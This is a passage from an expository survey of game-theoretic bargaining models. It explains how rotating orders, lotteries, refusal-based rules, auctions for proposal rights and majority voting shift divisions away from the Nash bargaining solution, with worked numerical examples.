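These are Rubinstein's equations for two players, except that player 1's discount factor is δ² instead of δ, as if player 1 were twice as impatient. The bystander's turn makes player 1 wait twice as long as player 2 to make a counteroffer, however short the rounds are, so the ratio of their shares stays near 1 to 2. If the cycle ran 1, 3, 2 instead, the delay would fall on player 2, and the limit would be (⅔, ⅓, 1). A fair lottery would give players 1 and 2 a half each. So the choice between taking turns and drawing lots matters here even when players lose almost nothing by waiting a round.

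Kultti and Vartiainen acknowledge that their equilibrium is not the only one. With a discount factor of 0.9, when player 3 proposes, players 1 and 2 will together accept 0.9 of the pie. Player 3 already has the full benefit and cannot use the remaining 0.1. In Kultti and Vartiainen's equilibrium player 3 leaves it undivided, but player 3 would lose nothing by giving it away. If player 3 always gave it to player 1, the limit would be (⅔, ⅓, 1), and if player 3 always split it equally, the limit would be the Nash solution. Kultti and Vartiainen therefore change the problem slightly, so that player 3 can always gain a little by giving the others less. The stationary equilibrium is then unique and still close to (⅓, ⅔, 1).

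The same thing happens in a more realistic setting. Suppose three players share an ordinary pie and the law limits player 3 to a fifth of it. The Nash solution is (0.40, 0.40, 0.20). Under the rotating order 1, 2, 3, if player 3 again gives the others no more than they require, the shares approach (0.333, 0.467, 0.200). Player 1 gets a third, as it would without the law, and player 2 gets everything player 3 loses. Fixed fees and limits on what one party may receive are common in real negotiations, so corners of this kind can arise in practice.

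On a smooth frontier this cannot happen, because a small sacrifice by any player can benefit the others in any proportions the proposer chooses. Everyone then bargains against everyone else on the same terms. At a corner, player 3's sacrifice may not benefit the others, and the bargaining is then effectively between players 1 and 2. With two players the problem never arises, since each faces a single opponent.

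The equilibrium can also differ from the Nash solution when the players choose a point on a line, such as a tax rate or the location of a bus stop. Britz and colleagues report that Herings and Predtetchinski earlier found no general relationship between the two in such games. Suppose three neighbours live at 0, 0.8 and 1 on a street of length 1. Each values a bus stop at 1 minus its distance from home, and gets nothing if they never agree. Under a fair lottery with little discounting, the bus stop ends up near 0.667, while the Nash solution is 0.638.

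When the neighbour at 0 proposes, any location good enough for the neighbour at 1 is also good enough for the one at 0.8. The exact preferences of the neighbour at 0.8 therefore do not affect the equilibrium, although they do affect the Nash product. When the players divide a pie, the proposer can reduce each responder's share separately, so everyone's preferences affect the equilibrium.

### What does convergence prove?

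Such results may not prove much, partly because it is easy to invent a game that leads to any solution one likes.

In *An Implementation-theoretic Approach to Non-cooperative Foundations*, Bergin and Duggan show how to construct a game for any cooperative solution with three or more players. Each player names one of the outcomes the solution recommends. If all the players, or all but one, name the same outcome, it takes effect. Otherwise, a default takes effect, which the designer has chosen from the recommended outcomes. No player can bring about an outcome the solution doesn't recommend, so the game "supports" the solution. Bergin and Duggan use this construction to show that the existence of a supporting game proves very little, not as a serious model of bargaining.

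Bergin and Duggan trace the difficulty to games whose rules depend on the players' preferences, so that whoever writes the rules must know the players' utilities. People who write a constitution or a company charter have to set a procedure without knowing the preferences of those who will use it. They therefore ask for a single set of rules, stated in terms of physical outcomes, that leads to the solution whatever the preferences are. This is a sensible test, and taking turns or drawing lots does well on it, because anyone can follow the instruction "propose a division of the pie" without knowing anyone's utility function.

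Even with natural rules, Serrano is reluctant to call such a result a "foundation" of the Nash solution, because the word suggests something solid and a model with a precise order of moves often isn't. He thinks the word fits the axioms better, since they express general principles. In his view, a strategic result is valuable because it shows which kinds of procedure lead to the solution. He contrasts this with the view of Abhinay Muthoo, who argued in a 1999 book that a cooperative solution is relevant mainly because such procedures exist.

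The corner problem supports Serrano's caution. Kultti and Vartiainen point out that rounding off any corner very slightly makes the frontier smooth. This barely moves the Nash solution, but the limit of the rotating game jumps from (⅓, ⅔, 1) to near (½, ½, 1). The jump suggests a problem with the strategic prediction, which can depend on tiny details of the model. It also means that if the corner is only slightly rounded, offers may have to be extremely frequent before the Nash formula becomes a good approximation.

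They also consider the opposite reading, that the axioms are at fault. When one player's payoff becomes completely independent of the others', the players' relationship changes, and Nash's independence axiom ignores this. On this reading, the rotating game captures a real feature of the situation. That is hard to accept in the case of the agent with the fixed fee, since player 2 has an advantage only because he happens to sit before player 3 in the cycle. If the parties had agreed to such a cycle, however, the advantage would be real.

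The strongest reply to Serrano is that the theorem connects the weights in the weighted Nash solution to something one might observe, how often each side gets to make proposals. Economists often use this solution in applied work, for example to study how labour law affects the wages that unions and firms agree on. Britz and colleagues argue that this use requires a strategic account of where bargaining power comes from, and the axioms do not supply one.

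The same theorem is weaker as an argument for equal weights, because a suitable lottery over proposers can produce any weights, and so any efficient division that gives everyone something. For example, letting three players propose with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 supports the division (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) of an ordinary pie. The convergence results do support the form of Nash's product, which shows how attitudes to risk or delay affect the division once the weights are known. All of these results assume stationarity.

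Some theorists still use the word "foundation" and try to make the connection tighter. Duman and Trockel (2016), in *On non-cooperative foundation and implementation of the Nash solution*, modify Rubinstein's two-player game so that its equilibrium gives the Nash solution exactly, not just in the limit. But they conclude that such results, including their own, seldom work as a practical method for producing the Nash outcome when the designer does not know the players' preferences, because the possible preferences would have to be extremely restricted.

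Serrano's later survey, *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (2020), focuses more on using the procedures than on what they prove. He suggests, for example, that each country in the European Union could prepare a proposal for common funding, knowing that a lottery would choose which one went forward. Each would then have to consider what the others would accept. If the countries lose little by waiting, a fair lottery gives the winner only a slightly larger share than the others, so governments would risk little by agreeing to the draw.

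## Orders that depend on what has already happened

Rotating orders and lotteries choose the next proposer without regard to who refused the last offer. In many negotiations, though, past behaviour affects who proposes next. Someone who turns down an offer usually makes the counteroffer, some committees won't hear a second proposal from the same member, and people may pay or lobby for the right to propose. Rules like these change what each player could get by refusing, and therefore the division. Every player still has a veto in this section, and most of the results again assume stationarity.

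### Whoever refuses proposes next

Suppose the responders reply in turn, and the first to refuse makes the next proposal. With two players this is Rubinstein's game. With n equally patient players, let s be the share a proposer keeps. Any responder can refuse, propose in the next round and get s, which is worth δs today. The proposer therefore offers δs to each of the others, so

s + (n − 1)δs = 1, which gives s = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)δ).

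With three players and a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 0.357 and the others get 0.321 each, as in Krishna and Serrano's exit game. Under a rotating order the last player in line gets only 0.299, but here any responder who refuses an offer makes the next one.

The proposer also has to share what the players save by avoiding a delay. If player 2 refuses, the next round's division is worth 0.321 today to player 2 and 0.289 to each of the others. Agreeing at once saves 0.1 of the pie, of which player 1 gets 0.068 and player 3 gets 0.032. Under a rotation or a lottery, player 1 would keep the whole saving, but here player 3 could also refuse and become the proposer, so player 1 has to give player 3 part of it. The proposer's advantage is small even in large groups. With ten players, the proposer gets 0.110 and the others get 0.099 each, whereas a fair lottery would give the proposer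 0.19.

### What a refusal has to offer

In practice a refusal may only make a particular player more likely to propose next. Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2014), in *On the convergence to the Nash bargaining solution for action-dependent bargaining protocols*, study rules under which each player's chance of proposing next depends on who just refused. As players lose less from delay, the proposals approach a weighted Nash solution whose weights depend only on each player's chance of proposing after their own refusal.

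The case of a simple pie shows why. Let qⱼ be the chance that player j proposes after refusing, and let aⱼ be the amount that any other proposer would offer player j. If everyone, including the proposer, received their aⱼ, some amount R would be left over, and the proposer keeps it. After refusing, player j can expect aⱼ in the next round whoever proposes, plus R if player j is the one who does. Player j is therefore indifferent when

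aⱼ = δ(aⱼ + qⱼR).

Solving for aⱼ gives aⱼ = δqⱼR/(1 − δ), so the responders' shares are proportional to their q's. As δ approaches 1, R approaches 0 and the whole division becomes proportional to the q's. If player 1 always proposes after refusing, and players 2 and 3 each do so half the time, the division approaches (½, ¼, ¼).

The equation does not include a player's chance of proposing after somebody else refuses. Suppose that each of three players has only a 10% chance of proposing after their own refusal, but that player 1 proposes in the other 90% of cases when player 2 or 3 refuses. If all three were equally likely to refuse, player 1 would make about 63% of the later proposals, yet the division still approaches a third each. This is because player 1 decides whether to accept an offer by considering what happens after refusing it, and player 1 then has only a 10% chance of proposing.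 Under the Markov rules that Britz and colleagues analysed earlier, who refuses does not affect who proposes next, so the weights are the players' long-run frequencies of proposing.

The limit depends only on the ratios of the q's, but their size affects how close the players' shares are to it. When every q is 10%, the proposer gets 0.514 if the discount factor is 0.9 and 0.355 if it is 0.99.

If nobody can propose after their own refusal, every aⱼ is zero and the proposer takes everything, however patient the players are. This would happen if a chair never called on the person who had just objected. The objector could stop the current proposal, but someone else would then ask for the whole pie. If only one player has any chance of proposing after refusing, that player can get most of the pie as a responder. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 10% chance is enough to give them 0.908 of it.

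The working paper for this article, *On the convergence to the Nash bargaining solution for endogenous bargaining protocols* (2012), adds that when the proposer takes everything, the players' payoffs are in general inefficient. The whole pie is always divided, but the players face a gamble until they know who will propose. If each player's utility is the square root of their slice, a one-in-three chance of the whole pie gives each an expected utility of 0.333, while an equal split gives each a utility of 0.577.

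### When the players' claims don't fit the pie

More complicated rules can prevent an immediate agreement. Suppose player 1 makes the first offer, and whoever refuses it gets the right to make all later proposals, which lets that player take the whole pie. With a discount factor of 0.9, refusing is worth 0.9 of the pie to each of players 2 and 3, and player 1 can't offer both of them that much.

If player 2 replies first, player 2 will refuse. Accepting would help only if player 3 accepted too, which requires offering player 3 0.9 and leaves at most 0.1 for player 2. The players agree one round late and lose a tenth of the pie. In the simple game where the refuser proposes next, the two responders' claims of 0.321 each can easily be met from the pie, because a refuser would have to offer everyone else enough to accept.

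In *Delay, multiplicity, and non-existence of equilibrium in unanimity bargaining games*, Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2015) analyse the general case, in which the next proposer can depend on the current state of the talks and on who refuses. They show that stationary equilibria in which nobody randomises may involve delay or may not exist. Even when they exist, they can have several limits as the players become very patient. In an earlier version, *Equilibrium delay and non-existence of equilibrium in unanimity bargaining games*, they point out that the special cases in the earlier literature all have efficient equilibria of this kind. The weighted Nash formula is therefore reliable for a rotation, a lottery or a rule based only on who refused last, but it may not hold for a procedure that combines them.

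### One proposal each

Kim (2017), in *One Bite at the Apple*, studies a rule under which nobody may propose twice. In each round, a lottery picks the proposer from those who haven't yet had a turn. If no proposal has passed once everyone has had a turn, the talks end and everyone gets nothing.

Since the game has a last round, one can solve it backwards. With three players, the round-3 proposer takes the whole pie. In round 2, the proposer has to offer that player δ and can offer the round-1 proposer nothing, so the second proposer keeps 1 − δ. In round 1, neither responder knows which of them will propose next, so each expects an average of ((1 − δ) + δ)/2 = ½ in round 2, which is worth δ/2 today. The first proposer therefore offers each responder δ/2 and keeps 1 − δ.

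With a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1 and the others get 0.45 each. The proposer keeps the whole 0.1 saved by avoiding delay, but would get nothing after a refusal, because a player who can't propose again can't make the others give up a share in exchange for a vote. Under an ordinary fair lottery, the same player could expect 0.3 after a refusal.

The calculation is similar for n players. The others expect to divide the whole pie among themselves in the next round, so each accepts δ/(n − 1), and the first proposer keeps 1 − δ whatever the size of the group. Going first is a disadvantage when δ is above (n − 1)/n. This threshold is ⅔ for three players and 0.9 for ten. When ten players have a discount factor of 0.9, each gets 0.1. With the same discount factor and more than ten players, the first proposer still keeps 0.1 but each of the others gets less, because they divide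 the remaining 0.9 among more people.

Player 1 would have the same handicap without the draw. If the players knew from the start that they would propose in the order 1, 2, 3, player 1 would still get 0.1, while players 2 and 3 would get 0.09 and 0.81. The draw only averages the shares of players 2 and 3.

As δ approaches 1, the division approaches (0, ½, ½), so the Nash solution is a poor approximation even when the players are identical. This division makes the product of the players' gains zero, the lowest it can be. The theorems that lead to the Nash solution don't apply, because players lose the right to propose and the talks end after three rounds. Making offers faster doesn't help if there are still only three. Each player expects a third before the first draw, but the first proposer's actual share is far from a third.

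In a later paper, Kim (2019), in *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative Bargaining*, lets everyone propose again once all the players have had a turn. The first proposer can then wait for a new cycle, which begins three rounds later and in which they can expect a third. So with three players the first proposer's share is

1 − δ + δ³/3.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.343 and each of the others gets about 0.329. At a discount factor of 1, everyone gets a third. Kim shows that one extra round is enough to raise the first proposer's share from 0.1 to the same 0.343 at a discount factor of 0.9, if the players draw lots to decide who makes this fourth and final proposal.

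Kim argues that giving each member one turn to propose is fairer than repeated lotteries, which may let one member propose several times before others have had a turn. The rule does equalise opportunities to propose, but with three patient players and no second cycle, it produces less equal shares than the lottery, and the first proposer loses out. A group that wants equal treatment should therefore leave some chance of returning to earlier proposers. This need not add many rounds, since equilibrium offers pass at once and the chance is never used.

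### Selling the first move

If the right to propose is valuable, players may be willing to give up part of the pie for it. *Equilibrium analysis of N-seller and N-buyer Bargaining Games* (Li, 2015) adds a bidding stage to Rubinstein's two-player game. Player 1 names a fraction w of the pie, which will go to whoever does not make the first offer. Player 2 then chooses which of them makes the first offer in the bargaining over the rest.

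Player 2 will choose the better position, which leaves player 1 with the worse one. Player 1 therefore does best to choose a price that makes the two positions equally good, like someone who cuts a cake when the other person picks the slice. With discount factors δ₁ and δ₂, player 1's total share is

(1 − δ₂) / (2 − δ₁ − δ₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the price is 0.05. The first proposer takes 0.5 from the remaining 0.95, and the responder takes 0.45 in addition to the 0.05 already received, so each ends up with half. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8, player 1 gets 0.667, which lies between the 0.714 from going first and the 0.643 from going second. The more patient player keeps an advantage, but it no longer matters who proposes first.

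This works because the price stays between the players. Li describes the result as exactly the Nash solution, but it matches the equal-weight Nash solution only when the players are equally patient. Otherwise, one has to choose weights or utilities that make the two match.

### Competing for the floor

The outcome is worse when players spend resources to win the right to propose. In Yildirim (2007), *Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition*, players choose how much effort to spend before each round, and a player's chance of proposing can equal their share of the total effort. Effort could mean lobbying a mediator or hiring experts to present a case.

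Suppose there are three equal players. Let C be the total cost of effort in a round, as a fraction of the pie. The players together expect 1 − C from the next round, which is worth δ(1 − C) today. A proposer who gave everyone, including themselves, the value of a refusal would have this much left:

R = 1 − δ(1 − C).

R is the prize for winning the right to propose. If the others spend X in total, a player who spends x expects a net gain of xR/(x + X) − x. In equilibrium, each of the three players spends 2/9 of R, so their total spending, C, is ⅔ of R. With a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets half the pie and the others get a quarter each. R is then 0.25 and C is 0.167, a sixth of the pie's value.

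Without the effort in later rounds, the prize would be only 0.1 and the players would spend 0.067. The prospect of more effort in another contest makes refusing less attractive, so the proposer can take more and players compete harder in the current contest.

Ali (2015), in *Recognition for sale*, replaces Yildirim's contest with an auction in which the highest bidder proposes and everyone pays their bid. Equal players then spend the full value of the prize, so C equals R. The only solution is C = 1, which means the players' bids add up to the whole pie on average. A refusal is therefore worth nothing, and the first proposer takes everything even though everyone has a veto.

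Ali also considers selling only part of the power. With probability λ the highest bidder proposes, and otherwise a fair lottery decides. Equal players then spend λ times R. Both models therefore lead to the same formula,

C = φ(1 − δ) / (1 − φδ),

where φ is the fraction of the prize that the players spend. In Yildirim's contest with n players, φ is (n − 1)/n.

| How three equal players choose the proposer | φ | Total cost (δ = 0.9) | Proposer's share before costs (δ = 0.9) | Total cost (δ = 0.99) |
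|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair lottery | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Auction with λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.010 |
| Chance proportional to effort | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.020 |
| Auction with λ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.684 | 0.083 |
| Auction with λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cost in Ali's result falls sharply when chance plays even a small part. At a discount factor of 0.99, leaving a tenth of the decision to chance cuts the cost from the whole pie to about 8% of it. Few real contests are so decisive that the slightest extra effort always wins, so the last row is best read as an upper limit. The cost can still be high in large groups. Yildirim's contest has a φ of 0.9 with ten players, who spend almost half the pie when the discount factor is 0.9.

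### Players who differ

In Yildirim's model under unanimity, players who differ only in patience put in the same effort, because becoming the proposer is worth the same to each of them. More patient players still do better, since they must be offered more for their votes. If the three discount factors are 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, the players' expected payoffs net of effort are 0.156, 0.234 and 0.469. Total effort is 0.141, compared with 0.167 when all three discount factors are 0.9, because the most patient player must be offered so much that proposing is worth less to everyone.

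Differences in the cost of bidding matter more in Ali's auction. In his example, three players have a discount factor of ½, and a bid of size b costs them b/3, b/2 and b respectively. Player 1, whose bids cost least, has an expected payoff of ½ after costs, and the others expect nothing. If player 2 or 3 wins the floor, they have to give player 1 a quarter of the pie. With the same bidding costs, player 1's expected payoff rises to 0.833 at a discount factor of 0.9 and to 0.980 at 0.99. The others hardly compete, because if they won the auction they would have to offer player 1 nearly everything.

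Even a small advantage has this effect when offers are frequent. If player 1's costs are 5% below player 2's, and player 3's are higher still, player 1 expects 0.840 at a discount factor of 0.99, but would expect nothing if the costs were exactly equal. The prediction is hard to apply because it changes so much with a small difference in costs, and nobody could measure the costs accurately enough.

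### Is the money wasted?

Yildirim treats effort as a pure loss, which makes unanimity the best voting rule for identical players. If two votes out of three were enough, the loss at a discount factor of 0.9 would rise from 0.167 to about 0.52, because a proposer would need only one other vote and the prize would be larger.

The conclusion depends on players having to compete again in every round. Quérou and Soubeyran (2010), in *On the (In-)Efficiency of Unanimity in Multilateral Bargaining with Endogenous Recognition*, assume that players make one effort at the start, which fixes their chances of proposing for the whole negotiation. When the players differ slightly in patience, a rule that requires fewer votes can waste less than unanimity. In *Voting Rules in Bargaining with Costly Persistent Recognition*, Quérou and Soubeyran (2011) find that an equilibrium may not exist, because a player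 may prefer to look weak. A weak player accepts a smaller share in return for a vote, so proposers seek out weak players when a proposal doesn't need every vote.

If a chair sells the right to propose in Ali's auction for bribes, the chair gains what the players lose. Ali suggests that the harm from selling power could explain why societies treat it as corruption, but when the bribes only transfer money, this explanation depends on side effects. One is that letting the proposer take everything is inefficient if people value additional pie less the more they have. Another is that players who expect to bid away all their gains have no reason to make the pie bigger. If equal players can first invest in the pie, none of them do, and if its size varies from round to round, they settle at once instead of waiting for a larger one.

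Effort can also be useful, as when managers compete for promotion by doing their jobs well. In *Orchestrating Organizational Politics*, Fu, Wu and Zhu (2024) let a designer who benefits from effort choose both the voting rule and how effort translates into chances of proposing. The designer can always achieve the best result by letting the proposer decide alone, which makes the whole pie the prize for becoming proposer. This holds even if the designer's only aim is to give everyone an equal chance of proposing. The designer does not directly care how unequal the final shares are.

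## Majority voting: a known order can give the first proposer everything

A majority can pass a proposal without the consent of everyone else, so a proposer doesn't have to offer every member a share. Most later work on this kind of bargaining starts from the model in *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989). An odd number of legislators, n, divide a fixed budget whose size doesn't depend on which majority agrees. In each round, a fair lottery picks a proposer, who proposes a division. It takes effect if more than half the members, including the proposer, vote for it. Otherwise, a new round begins with another lottery, and payoffs are multiplied by the discount factor δ.

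In the stationary equilibrium, members agree at once. As with a fair lottery under unanimity, each member's vote costs δ/n, which is today's value of the 1/n that the member expects from a new draw. The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides their own. The proposer pays for exactly that many, gives the other members nothing and keeps

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

With three players and a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 0.7, one partner gets 0.3 and the third player gets nothing. Under unanimity the proposer keeps only 0.4, because they need both other players' votes.

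Under majority rule, unlike unanimity, the proposer keeps most of the advantage when rounds are short. With a discount factor of 0.99, a proposer in a group of three still receives 0.67 of the budget. In a very large legislature of patient members, the proposer gets about half.

Each of the three players still expects a third before the draw, as under any efficient and symmetric axiomatic solution. But the actual shares are very unequal, which matters to risk-averse players. Suppose each player's utility is the square root of their slice and the players are very patient. A partner then accepts 0.2, and the proposer keeps 0.8. Each player's expected utility before the draw is 0.447, compared with 0.577 from an equal split.

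### How firm is this prediction?

The prediction depends on stationarity, as it does under unanimity. With five or more sufficiently patient players, every division is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium. For five players, the discount factor must be above 0.875, according to the online notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011). One defence of stationarity under unanimity was that a distant deadline leads to the same shares. That defence is weaker here because Peter Norman found that the stationary equilibrium is not the limit of equilibria in long finite games for most parameter values. Another defence is that the stationary equilibrium is the simplest one in a precise sense, which Baron and Ehud Kalai proved in 1993.

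Eraslan (2002), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, proves that each player's expected payoff is the same in every stationary equilibrium, even when players differ in patience and in their chances of proposing. If all players are equally patient, a higher chance of proposing never lowers a player's payoff, but it may not raise it.

Suppose that three players propose with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and have a discount factor of 0.9. If player 1 expected more than the others, the other two would have to offer player 1 a larger share to win the vote, so they would always choose each other as partners. Player 1 would then receive a share only when proposing and would end up expecting less than the others. In equilibrium, each player therefore expects a third of the total. Player 1 proposes in 40% of rounds but is the chosen partner in only 18%, while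 each of the others is the partner in 41%.

The same holds whenever each player's chance of proposing is between 9% and 47%. If player 1 proposes half the time and the others a quarter each, player 1 expects 0.355, compared with 0.5 under unanimity.

*Veto players and equilibrium uniqueness in the Baron–Ferejohn model* (2016) proves that the strategies are not unique. With a fair lottery, for instance, each proposer might toss a coin to choose a partner, or player 1 might always choose player 2, player 2 choose player 3, and player 3 choose player 1. The expected payoffs are the same either way. Eraslan and McLennan, in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in coalitional bargaining*, extend the uniqueness of payoffs to any rule about which groups can pass a proposal, including rules that give some members more votes than others.

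### Announcing the next proposer

In the Baron–Ferejohn game, nobody knows who will propose next, but real legislatures often publish a calendar or have rules about whose turn it is. If the lottery is still fair but the clerk announces each winner one round early, the first proposer gets the whole pie, even though everyone's chance of proposing in any later round is the same as before.

*Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2019) proves the general result. Suppose a proposal needs q votes out of n, where q is less than n, and in every round the players can rule out at least q of themselves as the next proposer. Then the first proposer takes everything in every stationary equilibrium. If the game has a known last round, this also holds in every subgame perfect equilibrium. The players' discount factors, chances of proposing and attitudes to risk make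 no difference.

In this equilibrium, each proposer asks for the whole pie, and everyone except the next proposer votes for it. These voters have no reason to refuse, because refusing would only pass the pie to the next proposer.

The harder part is to show that there is no other stationary equilibrium. For three players and an announced fair lottery, the argument is short. Let λ be the smallest share that a proposer keeps in any such equilibrium. Player 1 is proposing and everybody knows that player 2 will propose next. Player 2 will keep at least λ, so player 3 can expect at most 1 − λ from the next round, which is worth δ(1 − λ) today. Player 1 can buy player 3's vote for that amount and keep at least

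1 − δ(1 − λ).

If we know only that λ is at least 0, the formula with a discount factor of 0.9 implies that a proposer keeps at least 0.1. Using 0.1 as the new minimum gives 0.19, then 0.271, and the minimum climbs towards 1. In Shaked and Sutton's two-player proof, the same kind of repetition stops at 0.526, because the only responder is also the next proposer and can gain by refusing. Here player 1 can ignore the next proposer and deal with player 3.

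Ali and colleagues' full proof does not assume that the players are alike. Suppose the first proposer offers somebody a positive share, and let x be the largest share offered to any partner. The proposer chose this partner over the n − q members left out, so none of those members would accept less than x. At least n − q + 1 people, including the partner, therefore require x or more to vote yes. At least q people are known not to be the next proposer. The sizes of these two groups add up to more than n, so at least one person is in both.

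That person can't propose in the next round, so their vote is expensive only because someone else might make them a good offer. In at least one possible case, the next proposer must offer them x/δ or more. The same reasoning applies to that proposer, so someone in the following round must offer at least x/δ², and so on. If x is 0.01 and δ is 0.9, some proposer 44 rounds later would have to offer more than the whole pie. That is impossible, so x must be zero. (If the discount factors differ, the proof uses the highest.)

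### Why it takes both conditions

Neither a known order nor the ability to leave people out is enough alone to give the first proposer everything. The table gives the first proposer's share with three players and a discount factor of 0.9.

| | Lottery, next proposer unknown | Rotation, next proposer known |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0.400 | 0.369 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.700 | 1 |

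Under rotation with unanimity, everyone knows that player 2 will propose next, so player 2 will accept only a large share, and player 1 has to offer it because every vote is needed. In the Baron–Ferejohn game, player 1 can leave out one responder, but both responders have the same chance of proposing next, so neither will accept a small share. With rotation and majority rule, player 1 can leave out player 2 and win player 3's vote without offering player 3 anything.

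Player 3 accepts a bad offer from player 1 because player 2 would treat player 3 just as badly. If player 2 could make a binding promise to share the pie in the next round, player 3 could refuse player 1's offer and wait. But player 2 can't make such a promise in this model, and would do better to keep everything once it became the proposer. Player 1's power therefore comes from player 3 having no better offer to wait for, not from player 1 being likely to propose again.

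Ali and colleagues test whether the result survives several small changes. The theorem requires at least q people to have no chance of proposing next. If they each have at most a 1% chance instead, the first proposer offers no partner more than 0.083 when the discount factor is 0.9. When it is 0.99, the upper limit is 0.497, which rules out very little. But that limit covers the worst case, and actual offers can be much lower. In their three-player example, where players learn new odds for the next round each time, the first proposer still keeps about 0.98 when two players have a 1% chance each and the third has 98%, even if the players are extremely patient.

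The first proposer can still take everything when the players are patient and moderately dislike inequality. Someone who rejects an unfair division is likely to face another one in the next round, perhaps as the person left out. If some members can veto any proposal, the first proposer has to give them a share but still gives the others nothing.

Players who dislike risk would be better off without the calendar. In the square-root example, announcing the next proposer reduces each player's expected utility, calculated before the first draw, from 0.447 to 0.333. Ali and colleagues conclude that transparency about procedure can make outcomes less equal. That follows from the model, but a secret procedure has drawbacks that the model leaves out. For example, a chair could sell the right to propose.

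### Alice, Bob and Carol

The reasoning is easiest to follow when there is a last round. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol divide a dollar by majority vote. Everyone knows that Alice proposes first, Bob second and Carol third. The players do not discount later payoffs, and if all three proposals fail, each player gets a fallback payoff.

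Suppose the fallbacks are 0.1 for Alice, 0.2 for Bob and 0.6 for Carol. Carol has the best fallback and also makes the last offer. We can find the outcome by working backwards from that offer.

| Round | Proposer | Cheapest partner | Division (Alice, Bob, Carol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Carol | Alice, at 0.1 | (0.1, 0, 0.9) |
| 2 | Bob | Alice, at 0.1 | (0.1, 0.9, 0) |
| 1 | Alice | Carol, at 0 | (1, 0, 0) |

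Carol would get 0.9 in the third round, so Bob would have to give up too much to win her vote in the second. He would make a deal with Alice instead and leave Carol with nothing. Carol therefore expects nothing if she refuses Alice's offer in the first round, so Alice gets her vote without giving her anything.

Under unanimity, the same order and fallbacks would give Carol the largest share. In the last round she would have to offer Alice 0.1 and Bob 0.2, and would keep 0.7. Nobody would accept less in an earlier round, so the division would be (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) from the start.

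Changing the fallbacks rarely helps Carol. If Bob's fallback is lower than Alice's, Carol would choose Bob as her partner in round 3. Alice would then expect nothing from that round, so Bob could get her vote in round 2 without offering her anything and keep the whole dollar. Carol would again expect nothing, so Alice would take the whole dollar in round 1.

The one exception is when Alice and Bob each have a fallback of exactly 0.5 and Carol has none. Carol would then have to give one of them 0.5 for a vote in round 3. If she gave it to Alice, Alice and Carol would each expect 0.5 from round 3, so Bob would have to give one of them 0.5 for a vote in round 2. If he gave it to Carol, he and Carol would each expect 0.5 from round 2, so Alice could keep only half in round 1.

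Ali and colleagues prove a similar result for larger groups with patient players, even when the fallback divides the whole pie. The first proposer takes everything, although every other player would get something if the talks failed. The result requires a majority vote, at least seven players and three rounds, a different fallback for each player, and no bare majority whose fallbacks add up to the whole pie.

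This conclusion depends on each player working out what the others would do two rounds ahead. In the laboratory, Agranov and colleagues found much more equal divisions.

### Knowing only a little

Players can often rule out some of the possible next proposers, but not enough to meet the theorem's condition. Agranov and colleagues work out a case with three players and three rounds. A fair lottery picks each proposer, there is no discounting, and everyone's fallback is zero. One round ahead, the players learn of one person who will not propose. A majority needs two votes, so the theorem would require them to rule out two people.

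In round 3, the proposer takes everything. In round 2, there are two cases:

- With probability ⅓, the person ruled out is the current proposer. Each of the others then has an even chance of proposing last, so a vote costs ½ and the proposer keeps ½.
- With probability ⅔, it is one of the other two. That player expects nothing from round 3, and the proposer keeps the whole pie.

Before the announcement, the round-2 proposer therefore expects ⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × 1 = 5/6, and each of the others expects 1/12.

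The same two cases arise in round 1. If the players have ruled out the first proposer, each of the others has an even chance of getting 5/6 or 1/12 in round 2. A vote costs the average of these, 11/24, and the first proposer keeps 13/24. If they have ruled out one of the others, that player expects only 1/12, and the first proposer keeps 11/12. The first proposer's expected share is

⅓ × 13/24 + ⅔ × 11/12 = 57/72,

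or about 0.79. Agranov and colleagues print 55/72, or 0.76, but their own intermediate figures add up to 57/72. The difference doesn't affect their conclusion, which is that the share lies between ⅔ with no advance information and 1 when the next proposer is known.

The longer game supports the corrected figure. Each extra round changes the first proposer's expected share from a to 7/12 + a/4. The share is 1 with one round, 5/6 with two and 57/72 with three, and it approaches 7/9, or 0.778, as more rounds are added. Ali and colleagues' formula gives the same share for the infinite game with very patient players.

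Partial information doesn't help every proposer. A first proposer who learns that they won't propose next gets 13/24, or 0.54, less than the 0.67 they would get with no information. The average still rises because the announcement is twice as likely to be about someone else.

In a large legislature with majority rule and patient members, the first proposer's share depends on the fraction of members whom everyone can rule out as the next proposer. The first proposer gets 0.5 if no one can be ruled out, 0.6 if a quarter can, 0.75 if 40% can, and everything if half can. The share rises faster as the fraction grows, for two reasons. Today's proposer can find more members who will accept a small share, and those members will accept even less because tomorrow's proposer will also have more of them to choose from.

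### Letting others amend the proposal

So far the members have voted on each proposal as it stands, which legislators call a closed rule. Under an open rule, members can change a proposal before the vote. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, describe Baron and Ferejohn's version. After someone makes a proposal, a lottery picks another member to second or amend it. If that member seconds it, everyone votes on it. If the member amends it, the members choose between the two versions, and the winner goes into the next round, where another member can second or amend it.

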